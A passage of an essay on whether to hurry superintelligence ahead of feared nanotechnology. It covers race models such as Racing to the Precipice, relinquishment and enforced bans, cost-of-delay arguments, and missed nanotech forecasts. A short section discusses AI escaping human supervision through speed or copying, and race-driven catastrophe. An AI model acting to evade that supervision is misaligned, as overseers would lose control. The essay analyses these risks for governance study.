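An international programme would also have to deal with the loss of trade. In IEET's *War, Interdependence, and Nanotechnology*, Treder argued that countries able to make everything for themselves would have less reason to stay on good terms. Gubrud had made a similar argument, adding that new technology would at the same time open up the oceans and space for them to fight over.

CRN's main difficulty was timing. In August 2003, Phoenix expected molecular manufacturing within three decades and possibly within ten years, according to The Kurzweil Library's *Molecular Manufacturing* (2003). But Treder thought setting up an international administration might take twenty years, according to Foresight Institute's *CRN Issues Call for Global Administration of MNT*. If both were right, the technology might arrive ten years before anyone was ready to control it. Faster research would widen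 this gap unless the same effort also sped up the diplomacy.

### How a race for AI would differ

Carl Shulman, who worked on arms races and AI at the Singularity Institute from about 2009, asked how closely an AI race would resemble the nuclear one. In a 2011 extended abstract, he and Stuart Armstrong identified three differences: with AI, a small lead might be decisive, the research itself might cause a catastrophe, and a treaty would be harder to verify.

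Shulman and Armstrong expected the advantage of getting AI first to come mainly from faster research, much more than from ordinary military uses such as drones. If AI made research ten times faster, a country that got it four years before its rival could do forty years' worth of research before the rival caught up in AI. The first five nuclear powers were years apart, testing their first bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964, even though the Soviet Union had spies in the American project and Britain had taken part in it. Shulman and Armstrong thought that a gap of many technological generations might let the leader safely disarm a nuclear power, which a single new weapon probably would not.

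This partly answers Gubrud's doubt about decisive leads, because a lead of a few years could be decisive if progress becomes much faster. But it also gives every government that believes the argument a strong reason to reach that point first and to keep control of any AI that could speed up research this much.

The danger of an accident during the research has little precedent. The nearest case is the fear that the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere. Informal calculations at the time suggested that this was extremely improbable, so the episode is little evidence of whether leaders would give up a decisive advantage to avoid a serious risk of killing everyone. Shulman and Armstrong thought that leaders might have to make that choice with AI. The whole world would share the risk of an accident, while most of the benefit would go to whoever finished first, so a government acting in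 its own interest would accept more risk than is good for humanity.

Some ways of going faster would also make an AI harder to supervise. Extra computing power could let it think at superhuman speed or run as a very large number of copies, and people could no longer follow its work in detail. Shulman and Armstrong expected the countries with the most optimistic or cavalier view of the danger to tend to take the lead. This is a particular problem for Drexler's advice, since the winner may be ahead partly because it underestimates the risk. Shulman and Armstrong thought people could very probably avoid a disaster with plenty of time and a central, careful effort, and that a treaty providing both would be more valuable than nuclear arms control. They also suggested that whoever gained a decisive advantage from early AI might enforce safety rules, so that everyone could take the later steps more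 slowly.

### The model in *Racing to the Precipice*

The abstract announced a mathematical model of such a race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a later version, in which each team has a capability, its ability to build AI, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of success and a 30% chance of causing a disaster, whatever safety levels the other teams chose.

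Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the others. If *e* is 0, it doesn't care which team succeeds, and if *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and *µ*, with every value equally likely. When *µ* is large, capability matters much more than anything a team can gain by taking risks.

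The three then looked for a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of choices such that no team can do better by changing only its own. The easiest case is the one in which nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. Every team then chooses the same safety level *s*, and each of the *N* teams has a 1/*N* chance of winning. If one of them lowers its safety by a percentage point, its chance of winning rises by 1/*µ* points, and winning is worth *se* more to it than letting a rival win. But it also adds a point of disaster risk in the cases where it would have won anyway, which make up 1/*N* of the total. The gain and the loss balance when:

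*s* = *µ* / (*eN*)

If this is 1 or more, every team takes full precautions. With two teams, *µ* = 1 and *e* = 1, safety is 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, the chance of disaster is 80%. Each of the five is less likely to win, so it expects to lose less by making its own AI more dangerous.

If every team knows the others' capabilities, the strongest team always wins, but its lead limits how careful it can be. Its safety level equals its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. For example, if it leads the second team by 0.2 and *e* is 0.5, its safety level is 0.4. To overtake it, the second team would have to cut its own safety to just under 0.2, which would give it about a 20% chance of a success worth 1. If it lets the leader win, there is a 40% chance of a success that it values at 0.5. Both options are worth about 0.2, so the second team has no reason to overtake.

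In between is the case where each team knows only its own capability. Weaker teams then take fewer precautions. Putting *µ* = 1 into the formulas for all three cases gives these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity (*e*) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
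| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Lower enmity always reduces the risk in the model, because a team that minds a rival's success less has less reason to take risks. Adding teams usually increases it. When all teams know each other's capabilities, this happens because the second team tends to be closer to the leader, with an average capability gap of a third for two teams and a sixth for five. But adding teams can reduce the risk when capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own. With *µ* = 5 and *e* = 0.5, the risk is 3% for two teams but about 1.3% for five, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others.

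Armstrong and colleagues found that a race is always safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that learns it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to take risks it would otherwise avoid. But when *e* is 0.5 in the table, knowing every team's capability is safer than knowing only one's own, because a team that knows it has a large lead can be more careful.

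They thought the best way to reduce the number of teams was to encourage groups to merge. They also suggested building trust, sharing discoveries, and directing research towards approaches in which a team gains little by taking risks. Secrecy about capabilities could reduce the danger in some cases, but it could also make it harder for teams to trust one another enough to reach an agreement.

The percentages depend on invented values of *µ* and *e*, so they are not forecasts. The model is also probably too optimistic in assuming that every team knows exactly how dangerous its own choices are. A team that wrongly thinks its AI is safe would take too few precautions without realizing it, and both Legg and Shulman worried about this kind of competitor.

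### Racing a deadline when others can join

In the model, a lone team would take every precaution because it has nobody to beat. But a project trying to build superintelligence before nanotechnology arrives could create rivals as it seeks support. To attract money and staff, it has to persuade people that the first superintelligence will decide humanity's future. Anyone who believes this, including a government, has a reason to want to build that superintelligence themselves.

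Even one new rival can change whether hurrying is worthwhile. In the earlier example with a 20% risk from an unhurried AI and a 30% risk from nanotechnology, hurrying was worthwhile only if the hurried AI's risk stayed below 44%. If the project attracts one rival with an enmity of 1, the risk in the model rises above that limit, to between 50% and 67% depending on what the teams know. If *µ* is 2 instead of 1, however, the risk is between zero and 42%, and hurrying is still worthwhile. Nobody in 2000 knew how much a team could gain by skimping on safety, so nobody could tell which of these results was closer to the truth.

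Yudkowsky's original plan would have attracted more competitors than most plans, because an open-source design would have helped potential rivals as well as volunteers. He hoped that outsiders would take little interest, but governments would probably be interested in the argument that AI could decide a war. Soviet spies infiltrated even the Manhattan Project, despite its secrecy.

A second team is much less of a problem if it only wants to beat the same deadline. Two groups that both want a friendly AI before a nanowar, and don't mind which of them builds it, have almost no enmity. Neither has a reason to cut corners to beat the other, and they could merge. The bigger worry for the donor is drawing into the race a military programme or a company that wants the technology for itself.

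Someone who agrees with Drexler might reply that a responsible team with a large lead can be careful and still win. This is true in the model as long as the leader knows how far ahead it is. The model also gives the donor a reason to be careful about whom she funds. Suppose that *e* is 1, that everyone knows everyone's capability, and that the two best teams have capabilities of 0.8 and 0.5. The leader's safety is 0.3, so the chance of disaster is 70%, and its winning score is 0.5. If the donor raises the leader's capability to 0.9, the chance of disaster falls to 60%, but the winning score stays at 0.5 because the leader uses all of its extra capability to be more careful. If she instead raises the second team's capability to 0.6, the winning score rises to 0.6 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%.

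The model doesn't include dates, but if a higher score means finishing sooner, a donor can't get both speed and safety. Money for the leader makes the AI safer but doesn't bring it forward, while money for the second team brings it forward by making it more dangerous. Supporting both teams equally, in the hope that one of them will beat nanotechnology, brings the AI forward but leaves the gap between the teams unchanged, so the AI is no safer.

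An outside deadline would also change how the leading team uses its lead. In the model, the leader has no reason to finish sooner than it must to win. But a team that is two years ahead of its nearest rival and expects a nanowar in one year can't spend both years on safety. If it believes what Yudkowsky believed in 1999, it will use most of its lead to finish earlier, so a larger lead will improve safety much less than it does in the model.

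## Renouncing dangerous technologies, and the cost of delay

The donor could work for an agreement that nobody builds the dangerous technologies, instead of backing one side in a race. Joy (2000) called for this in *Why the future doesn't need us*, an article in *Wired* magazine. He was chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems and had helped create the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system, so readers could hardly dismiss him as an enemy of technology. Joy wanted to hold back both AI and nanotechnology, whereas Yudkowsky and Bostrom hoped to use AI against nanotechnology.

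### Why self-copying worried Joy

Joy had long thought of intelligent robots as science fiction. He began to worry in the autumn of 1998, when he heard Kurzweil argue in a hotel bar that they were a near-term possibility. The following summer, the physicist Brosl Hasslacher told him that molecular electronics, which uses single molecules as circuit elements, had become practical. Joy concluded that computers could keep improving at their usual pace for another thirty years, which would make them about a million times as powerful by 2030 as the personal computers of 2000. He thought that might be enough to build an intelligent robot. He also thought the breakthrough needed to build assemblers was quite likely within twenty years.

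Joy was afraid that somebody would use genetic engineering to make a plague. Nanotechnology could produce grey goo, or a weapon that attacked only one region or one genetically distinct group, so the attacker would not have to be suicidal. Robots might replace humans without anyone attacking. Joy quoted the roboticist Hans Moravec, who compared humans to the marsupials of South America. When a land bridge joined the continent to North America, slightly more efficient mammals from the north eliminated almost all of them within a few thousand years. Moravec thought that in a completely free market, robot industries would likewise bid up the price of matter, energy and space until humans could not afford to live.

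All three fields involve things that can copy themselves. "A bomb is blown up only once", Joy wrote, "but one bot can become many". He had worked on computer networks for much of his career, and knew that a program copying itself out of control could at worst disable a machine or network. An organism or robot that did the same could cause enormous physical damage.

Joy also worried that a few people could carry out an attack. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and closely guarded information, and biological and chemical weapons had usually required large programmes. He thought individuals or small groups could misuse the new technologies with knowledge alone, and called this "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". Companies were developing these technologies for profit, so governments could not simply confine them to national laboratories.

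Joy considered two other responses before settling on relinquishment. Humanity could spread into space, but most people would stay behind, and the same dangers might follow those who left. It could also build defences such as Drexler's active shield, but Joy feared that a shield might attack the biosphere, much as an immune system sometimes attacks the body. He thought that defences against engineered organisms and robots would be at least as dangerous as the threats they were meant to stop. He gave little argument for this, and it seems wrong for some defences, since a vaccine against an engineered virus is usually much less dangerous than the virus.

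### What relinquishment would require

Joy used "relinquishment" to mean limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". He did not say exactly which kinds. He was not trying to end genetic engineering, since he thought that rice with added vitamin A was probably a good thing if people developed it carefully. But how much would be lost under his proposal depends heavily on which kinds of knowledge he would have limited.

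His main precedent was the United States' unilateral decision to give up biological weapons. It had realised that these weapons would take enormous effort to create, but that rogue states and terrorists could then easily copy them. International treaties against biological and chemical weapons followed. This is good evidence that a state will sometimes give up a weapon it can do without, but weaker evidence that companies would give up a profitable technology or that everyone would keep such an agreement. The Biological Weapons Convention has no system of inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a large weapons programme after signing it.

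Joy admitted that verification would be difficult. Nuclear tests release radioactivity that other countries can measure, but a laboratory working on an assembler might look much like one working on computer parts. Inspectors would need access to companies' computers as well as their buildings, and the companies would want new protection for their trade secrets. Joy expected strong resistance to the loss of privacy. He also wanted scientists to adopt something like the Hippocratic oath and to report violations even if they would suffer greatly for it.

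Joy thought the greatest risk might be an arms race, because it would be very hard to stop once begun. J. Robert Oppenheimer and his colleagues in the Manhattan Project had hurried to build an atomic bomb because they feared Hitler would get one. When Germany surrendered, some physicists thought the work should perhaps stop, but it continued. Joy attributed this mostly to momentum, since the first test was so close. If he was right, a team that hurries to build AI before nanotechnology arrives may find it hard to slow down, even if it learns that nanotechnology is much further away than it thought.

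### Why a single breach could be enough

Bostrom argued that some bans work even if people break them. The ozone layer can still recover if a few factories go on making chemicals that destroy it. But with a ban on nanomachines that copy themselves in the wild, he wrote, "even a single breach could be terminal".

Suppose 1,000 laboratories could build such a machine, and each has a one in 10,000 chance of releasing one in any given year. The chance of at least one release is about 63% over ten years and about 95% over thirty. A ban might still gain enough time to prepare a defence, but it would be a poor permanent solution. Bostrom also doubted that responsible countries could always pay the others to join a treaty, even if it would make everyone better off, because each holdout would have a reason to wait for a better offer.

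In his 2008 chapter on AI and global risk, Yudkowsky sorted strategies by how many people must cooperate. Some need everyone and fail if even a small group refuses. Others need a majority, such as most voters in a country or most members of a legislature. Local strategies need only enough talent, money and determination in one place to complete a particular task. He thought that strategies needing everyone were unworkable and that majority strategies could sometimes work given decades to carry them out. He preferred local ones.

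By this test, giving up self-copying machines is a very unpromising strategy, because it works only if everyone takes part. A single group could build a Friendly AI, which makes that strategy more practical but not necessarily safer, because a single group could also build an unfriendly one.

Kurzweil, whose predictions had first alarmed Joy, accepted a narrower kind of relinquishment. He wanted developers to give up particular capabilities, such as machines that can copy themselves in the natural environment, but continue with the rest of nanotechnology. This would sacrifice far fewer benefits than Joy's proposal, and companies would have less reason to cheat. But a single violation could still be fatal, so Kurzweil also relied on defences.

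### Enforcing a ban by force

Bostrom's last resort was a pre-emptive strike on a country that refused to control its assemblers. He argued that developing such a technology without adequate regulation was already an act of aggression, because it would put the rest of the world at greater risk than firing several nuclear missiles in random directions. He thought the attack should do no more damage than necessary, and that the attackers might owe compensation to the country's people, many of whom would bear little responsibility. He wanted the public to discuss the principle in advance, because democracies might otherwise wait for proof of the danger, which could come as a disaster that killed everyone. His argument is hardest to apply to a country with nuclear weapons, which could answer a limited strike with a much larger one.

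Yudkowsky, who in 2000 had wanted AI researchers to evade regulation, now supports a ban on advanced AI that states would enforce, with military force if necessary. He defended it in January 2026 at an online discussion with three other veterans of the Extropians list: the philosopher Max More, the researcher Anders Sandberg and the futurist Natasha Vita-More. Stellar Moments' *Four Thinkers, One Question* (2026), a summary of the event, describes his example, in which the United States and China agree that nobody may build a superintelligence, North Korea breaks the agreement, and the two powers bomb its data centres with conventional weapons. According to Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), a report by a supporter of rapid AI development, Yudkowsky would count this as a success if humanity survived, even if it led to a conventional war.

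Such a treaty would not need everyone's consent, because two powerful states could force the others to comply, but they would still have to find every violation. Sandberg pointed out that nuclear weapons require massive enrichment facilities, whereas AI needs less equipment as it becomes more efficient, which makes it harder to monitor. A treaty might therefore work well for some years and then become steadily less reliable.

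A ban could also work too well and permanently halt technology, which Bostrom counted as an existential disaster. One of his examples was a world government that uses advanced surveillance to protect itself from any revolt, and a ban that no one could evade would probably need similar surveillance. In his 2026 paper on timing, Bostrom still worried that a short pause in AI development might become a permanent ban, or that the system for enforcing it might push the world towards totalitarianism.

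But in 2002 Bostrom thought outcomes such as permanent technological arrest much less likely than sudden extinction, and advised against letting them dominate people's thinking. Suppose that a twenty-year ban would cut the risk of extinction from 20% to 10%. By Bostrom's standard, the ban would be worthwhile as long as its chance of becoming permanent was below about 11%. The danger of technological arrest is therefore a strong objection to a ban with no planned end, but a weaker one to a ban that people can realistically expect to lift.

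### The argument that delay kills

Joy wrote that people should not pursue near-immortality without considering how much it added to the risk of extinction. More, who had opposed relinquishment since 2000, thought advocates of caution made the opposite mistake of forgetting what people lose by waiting. *AI and Human Change*, the announcement of the 2026 discussion, describes his "proactionary principle" as "progress guided by informed risk-taking". Under the principle, anyone who proposes a restriction should count the benefits people would miss as well as the harm they would avoid.

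For many transhumanists, the main benefit was an end to ageing and most disease. Bostrom gave the world's death rate in 2002 as 150,000 people a day, or about 55 million a year. If a friendly superintelligence could prevent most of those deaths, delaying it by a year would result in tens of millions more deaths. This would be roughly true even if the new treatments took decades to reach everyone, since a year's delay would postpone every stage by a year.

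This was a reason to hurry that did not depend on the risk of grey goo. The Singularity Institute once stated on its website that its mission was "to accelerate the arrival of the Singularity in order to hasten its human benefits". When a reader later asked about this, the Institute replied that the statement no longer reflected its position.

A user called rwallace took the argument further in *Why safety is not safe*, a June 2009 post on *Less Wrong*. It opens with a story set a thousand years later, in which a librarian travels by horse and cart, trying to learn why the civilisation that reached the Moon disappeared, but never finds out. In the story, progress stops without anyone causing a disaster, and humanity eventually dies out on a changing Earth without having left it again.

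rwallace's historical example was China, whose ocean-going ships were arguably still better than Europe's in the fifteenth century. Chinese fleets reached East Africa, but by the sixteenth century they had vanished, and historians still disagree about the underlying reasons. Europe carried on where China had stopped. rwallace feared that in a globalised world nobody would be left to do this, and that humanity's present chance to settle space might never return. He noted that more than fifty million people die each year for lack of better technology, but considered the closing window an even stronger reason to develop it "as soon as possible".

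If delay could end progress for good, it is itself an existential risk, and people can compare it directly with the risks of hurrying. The post does not estimate how likely that is. China's decline shows that a leading civilisation can lose its advantage, but not that it can never regain it. Slowing one or two technologies is also very different from giving up progress altogether.

In the comments, several readers argued that humanity was about to run out of oil and easily accessible minerals. Others answered that survivors could recycle the metal in abandoned buildings, and that even a poor society could spare a few per cent of its people for research. One reader, a sociology student, put the chance that scarce resources would halve average incomes in many wealthy countries within fifty years below 1%. He put the chance that, if this happened, there would be a large nuclear war between major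 powers that understood the danger below 5%. Together, these estimates put the chance of both below one in 2,000. He admitted that he had no great authority on the subject, but rwallace's post offers no better estimates.

Yudkowsky replied that he had already answered the post in *Raised in Technophilia*, his account of how he had once dismissed warnings about technology. Another commenter recalled that the physicist Leo Szilard had wanted to keep a measurement of purified graphite secret, while Enrico Fermi had wanted to publish it. German scientists did not know that such graphite would work in a reactor, so they depended on heavy water, and the Allies destroyed their source of it. The commenter thought secrecy had been the right decision, though the Germans would probably not have built a bomb anyway. Szilard's secrecy was a small example of what Joy wanted, and only a few scientists had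 to keep quiet. A reader who sympathised with rwallace objected that nobody can hide the truth forever, but Szilard needed to hide it only until the end of the war.

### One percentage point against ten million years

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom argued that anyone who wants to do as much good as possible in total should care much more about safety than speed. If humanity could eventually settle a large part of the universe, every year of delay prevents an enormous number of future lives, which seems to favour haste. But he calculated that reducing existential risk by a single percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

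The reason is that galaxies last for billions of years. Suppose that humanity could flourish for *T* years, each equally valuable, and that its chance of surviving the arrival of superintelligence is *p*. If waiting *D* years raises that chance by one percentage point, the delay breaks even when:

(*p* + 0.01)(*T* − *D*) = *pT*

This gives *D* = 0.01*T* / (*p* + 0.01). If *T* is one billion years and *p* is 0.99, the delay can be ten million years. If *p* is 0.8, it can be about twelve million years. A longer future allows a longer delay.

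But the calculation assumes that nothing else can kill everyone during the wait. If other dangers carry a 0.1% risk of extinction each year and *p* is 0.8, waiting for the extra percentage point is worthwhile for only about twelve years. People who feared nanotechnology in 2000 thought the yearly risk would soon be much higher, so they could accept everything in *Astronomical Waste* and still want AI as early as possible, giving up only the argument that speed is valuable in itself.

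The answer changes again if only people now alive count. The world's population has grown since 2002, and in his 2026 paper Bostrom put deaths at 170,000 a day, or about 62 million a year. That is roughly 0.8% of everyone alive. With each year of delay, then, 0.8% of the people who could have benefited die, and after about eighteen months this loss outweighs the extra percentage point of safety. The table compares the three cases, with *p* at 0.8 throughout.

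| Whose future counts | Yearly risk of extinction while waiting | Longest worthwhile delay |
|---|---|---|
| All generations | None | 12 million years |
| All generations | 0.1% | 12 years |
| People now alive | None | 18 months |

Even someone who cares only about living people, as in the last row, should accept a year's delay for an extra percentage point of safety.

### If only people now alive count

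Bostrom had noticed this difference in 2002. Many people alive today badly want to live to see a much better future. If their survival is a large part of what makes that future desirable, he wrote, even a smooth transition eighty years later would be an existential disaster, because almost all of them would be dead. This would not hold if life extension improved or many people had themselves frozen after death. He left open whether anyone should judge the future this way.

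His 2026 paper does judge it this way, but several of its results depend on how he models death rates. His basic models assume that people die at a constant rate of 2.5% a year, which leaves them forty years on average. This is about three times the present death rate, because today's population is fairly young and most of its deaths will come later. At 2.5% a year, the eighteen months in the table would shrink to six months. The constant rate therefore probably makes short delays look more harmful than they are.

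His finding that developing superintelligence would increase life expectancy at almost any risk below 97% also assumes it would cure ageing. If it added only twenty years to the average forty that people have left, the limit would fall to 33%.

People would also disagree about timing even if they cared only about themselves. A frail 85-year-old may not survive a five-year delay, while a healthy 20-year-old almost certainly will. Bostrom thought that old, sick or poor people should generally prefer an earlier launch, and that giving extra weight to the worst off would make the best launch date earlier.

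Bostrom rejected the opposite view, that a life is complete at around seventy and further years add little, partly because people may confuse old age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it. He cited a study of hospital patients aged eighty or over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. Someone who does think a life is complete at seventy should want to wait longer, because the young have more to lose from a failed launch and the old less to gain from a successful one.

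In a reply to readers, Bostrom wrote that he would not argue that considering only living people was the correct approach, or the one he would endorse all things considered. He thought it might be part of a more plausible view.

### Whether the dying need superintelligence

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares answer the argument from the death toll in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book. They agree that delaying a *friendly* superintelligence would lead to more deaths, but they expect a rushed one to kill everyone, including the sick and dying people it was supposed to save. They also argue that humanity does not have to choose between building superintelligence now and never having it, because people could take the time to build it properly.

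This is a good objection to Bostrom's 97% figure, which comes from comparing an immediate launch with no launch at all. It is weaker against his later models, in which people can wait while safety improves. The disagreement over those models is mostly about how dangerous AI is and how quickly further work would make it safer.

Yudkowsky and Soares also propose helping people who are dying through medical research, which can continue without superintelligence and which narrow AI systems can speed up. Bostrom's paper supports this part of their answer. If people became confident that age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, he writes, it might make sense to launch superintelligence in fifty years, because no more people would die during that wait than during a delay of less than ten years at present. But he thought large reductions in mortality were unlikely to come quickly,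 because new treatments need long clinical trials and then have to reach people around the world.

Yudkowsky and Soares recommend that people who will die before medicine improves have their brains preserved until someone can restore them. They think an AI able to offer immortality could almost certainly revive a person from an appropriately preserved brain. They may be right, but nobody has ever revived anyone this way, and the method can save only people whose brains are preserved in time. It does at least give a person who would risk everyone else's life to avoid their own death an alternative that endangers nobody else.

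They also point out that nobody has asked the sick and dying whether they would endanger their families for a possible cure, or asked the families whether they agree. Bostrom accepted that an old person might prefer a later launch for a grandchild's sake. But he thought that younger people might prefer an earlier one for the sake of their parents and grandparents, and that the two effects might roughly cancel out.

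More repeated the case against delay at the discussion in January 2026. He argued that everyone is dying of ageing, and that blocking an AI that could prevent this would also lead to deaths. He thought that only a worldwide authoritarian regime could really stop AI, and that such a regime would itself be a grave threat. He did not see why several AIs with different training should all turn against humanity. Yudkowsky answered that an AI with a thousand goals, none of them friendly to humans, would treat people much as an AI with a single unfriendly goal would. He thought that he and the others disagreed about what would happen, not about what they valued.

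Yudkowsky had some hope for making humans more intelligent, because many people start out friendly and it is easier to check whether they stay that way. He suggested that a hundred "extremely paranoid" uploaded people might carefully modify one member of the group, observe the changes and gradually reach superintelligence. In 1999, he had seen no reason to trust a former human more than an AI.

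## Whether nanotechnology was as close and dangerous as claimed

The danger of waiting for a safer AI depends on what else might kill people in the meantime. In 2000, participants in this debate mostly feared molecular nanotechnology, and most of the dates they predicted for its arrival have now passed.

### The forecasts and what happened

In his plan, Yudkowsky was nearly certain that nanotechnology would arrive by 2020 if work continued at its current pace. In January 1999, he had been less definite, calling it "a wild card that could stay unplayed or enter the game at any time". Kurzweil (2003) allowed more time, predicting in *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly* that by the 2020s molecular assembly would help to fight poverty and disease, clean up the environment and lengthen lives.

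| Forecaster | Year | Forecast | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drexler | 1995 | Nanotechnology in 2015 | Missed |
| Yudkowsky | 1999 | Nanowar before 2015 | Did not happen |
| Yudkowsky | 2000 | 95% chance of nanotechnology between 2002 and 2020 | Missed |
| Joy | 2000 | Assembler breakthrough quite likely within 20 years | Missed |
| Phoenix | 2003 | Within three decades, possibly within ten years | Ten years missed, three decades end in 2033 |
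| Kurzweil | 2003 | Useful molecular assembly by the 2020s | Not so far |

If Yudkowsky split his remaining 5% evenly between earlier and later dates, he gave nanotechnology only a 2.5% chance of arriving after 2020. Suppose someone in 2000 thought there was a 10% chance that his method was wrong, in which case nanotechnology would certainly arrive after 2020. When 2020 ended without an assembler, they should have raised that 10% to about 82%. The miss is therefore strong evidence against his curve, even for a reader who mostly trusted it at first.

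### What researchers can build

CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa, is trying to build structures atom by atom. Its researchers include Freitas and Merkle, who were already writing about molecular nanotechnology in the 1990s. In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) describe how the company placed pairs of carbon atoms at chosen spots on silicon.

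They used a scanning tunnelling microscope, which normally moves a sharp tip over a surface and measures the tiny current between the two. In their version, tall molecules standing on a surface act as the tips, and the team builds on a flat silicon chip held above them. They work at 4 kelvin, about −269 °C. To place one pair of atoms, they:

1. knock two hydrogen atoms off the chip's hydrogen coating with pulses of voltage, which leaves two silicon atoms ready to bond
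2. strip the iodine cap from one of the tall molecules, exposing a reactive pair of carbon atoms
3. switch off the voltage and bring the chip and molecule together in tiny steps until the carbon bonds to the silicon
4. pull them apart, so that the carbon pair breaks off the molecule and stays on the chip

The team then moves to a fresh molecule for the next pair. This worked in 184 of 197 attempts. The largest pattern was an X made of nine pairs, or 18 carbon atoms. The team could also attach a second pair to one already on the chip, making a chain of four atoms. Building two such chains side by side takes four transfers, each with a success rate between 84% and 97%. If failures are independent, all four succeed about 70% of the time. *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (2026), from the same company, reports removing silicon atoms from chosen sites as well as adding carbon.

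In his plan, Yudkowsky mentioned the letters "IBM" spelled out in xenon atoms as a sign of how far nanotechnology had come. IBM's researchers arranged 35 atoms to form the letters in 1989, about twice as many as in the carbon X. But the xenon atoms only rested on a metal surface, while the carbon atoms formed the kind of strong bonds a machine part would need.

This is still very far from an assembler. The microscope is a large laboratory instrument, chemists have to make the tool molecules in advance, and the carbon patterns can't build anything. At the success rate for single pairs, the chance of making a hundred transfers without a mistake is about one in a thousand. The team can see mistakes in its images, but it would also need a reliable way to undo them.

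### Whether people could have known

Some people doubted the dates from the start. Brown had expected slow progress because assemblers would be complex. Yudkowsky had no good answer, since he didn't know how long the software would take.

The best-known critic, the chemist Richard Smalley, thought that assemblers were impossible. He had won a Nobel Prize in 1996 for discovering fullerenes, which are cage-shaped carbon molecules. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduces four letters that the two men exchanged. Smalley had argued that an assembler would need many tiny fingers to control the atoms in a reaction, but that the fingers would be too fat to fit and the atoms would stick to them.

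Drexler replied that his designs had no such fingers. An assembler would position whole reactive molecules, as enzymes and ribosomes do, and the atoms inside each molecule would stay bonded to their neighbours. Smalley then asked where the enzymes would come from. He said that known enzymes work in water, so a machine that relied on them could not make steel, copper or a silicon crystal. If Drexler had in mind a chemistry that worked without water, Smalley argued, chemists had failed to find it for centuries.

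Drexler answered that a nanofactory would use conveyors and positioning devices, not enzymes, to bring molecules together in the right place and keep them away from everything else they might react with. Smalley agreed that pushing two molecules together would produce a reaction, but thought it would usually be the wrong one. He expected the reactions that worked reliably to make up "a very, very short list".

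The Ottawa experiments partly support both of them. Mechanical positioning without water or enzymes produced the intended reaction most of the time, which Smalley had doubted. But Cowie and colleagues found that success depended as much on preparing the silicon as on choosing the right molecule, and the same carbon pairs produced a wide mix of results on unprepared silicon. Few reliable reactions are known so far.

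Neither Smalley nor Drexler gave a date. Smalley's argument, if correct, would have removed the deadline, but few people could judge the chemistry. A 2004 article in the magazine The New Atlantis claimed that nobody had sustained a scientific case against Drexler. Both men also had reasons to overstate their cases. Smalley worried that frightening stories would reduce public support for nanotechnology, while Drexler thought a false belief that it was impossible had held back American research.

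Drexler's description of the work ahead was better evidence against an early date. He wrote that "a collection of uncoordinated science projects" could not achieve molecular manufacturing, which would take a coordinated engineering effort in several stages, each producing the tools for the next. Yudkowsky's forecast assumed that work would continue as before, but if Drexler was right, that might never produce an assembler.

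An official American review was more cautious. Congress had asked whether molecular self-assembly, in which parts come together by themselves, could be used for manufacturing. The National Research Council's *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006) said that it could for materials and simple devices. But simple self-assembly cannot correct errors, so the chance of a perfect product falls towards zero as the number of parts grows.

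The committee then considered machines like Drexler's, which would need very few errors, very high speed and almost no wasted energy to make large objects. Drexler had offered technical arguments that this was possible, but hardly anyone had tested the key ideas by experiment. The committee concluded that the eventual capabilities of such systems "cannot be reliably predicted at this time", and recommended funding researchers who could produce demonstrations. Foresight Institute emphasised that recommendation in its headline, *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing*.

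The committee compared this kind of work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on reaching space by rocket and to studies of space elevators. Tsiolkovsky was right, but the first satellite came 54 years later, and nobody has built a space elevator. So a reader who accepted Drexler's physics could still have expected to wait half a century or more for the technology.

The committee also calculated that if the smallest features in industrial chip-making kept halving every five years, they would reach atomic size in about forty years, or around 2046. Eight halvings would take them from 90 nanometres, the size at the time, to about a third of a nanometre, roughly the distance between neighbouring atoms. This would allow chip-makers to draw very fine patterns, but it would not give them a machine that could copy itself. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson was more sceptical. In *The Singularity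 Is Far*, he accepted that people might have molecular nanobots and superintelligent AI in a century, but thought both less likely than enthusiasts supposed.

These doubts were good reasons to spread the forecast over many more decades, though they did not rule out nanotechnology arriving by 2020. A wider forecast would have made the case for hurrying AI much weaker.

### Factories that cannot escape

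Nanotechnology might also have been less dangerous than people feared, even if it had arrived on time. *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* (Phoenix and Drexler, 2004) argued that molecular manufacturing does not need machines that copy themselves. Drexler wrote in *You have been 'grey gooed'* (2004) that systems that do not replicate would be simpler and more efficient. The small machines in such a factory would stay in place and depend on outside supplies and instructions, so they could not survive in the wild.

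Like the precautions Bostrom listed, this makes accidents less likely but does not stop anyone from building a free-living replicator as a weapon. Drexler thought that nobody could build one with the tools of 2004, but that the laws of physics allowed it.

The paper does even less to rule out a nanowar. Drexler had told Smalley that a nanofactory could build more nanofactories. A state could therefore still double its arms industry repeatedly, even with every machine fixed in place, and that is enough for the arms race Gubrud described. Drexler complained that talk of grey goo had diverted attention from "strategic competition issues". Yudkowsky's deadline was also nanowar, so he could have accepted the whole paper without giving up that deadline.

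### Which technology was coming first

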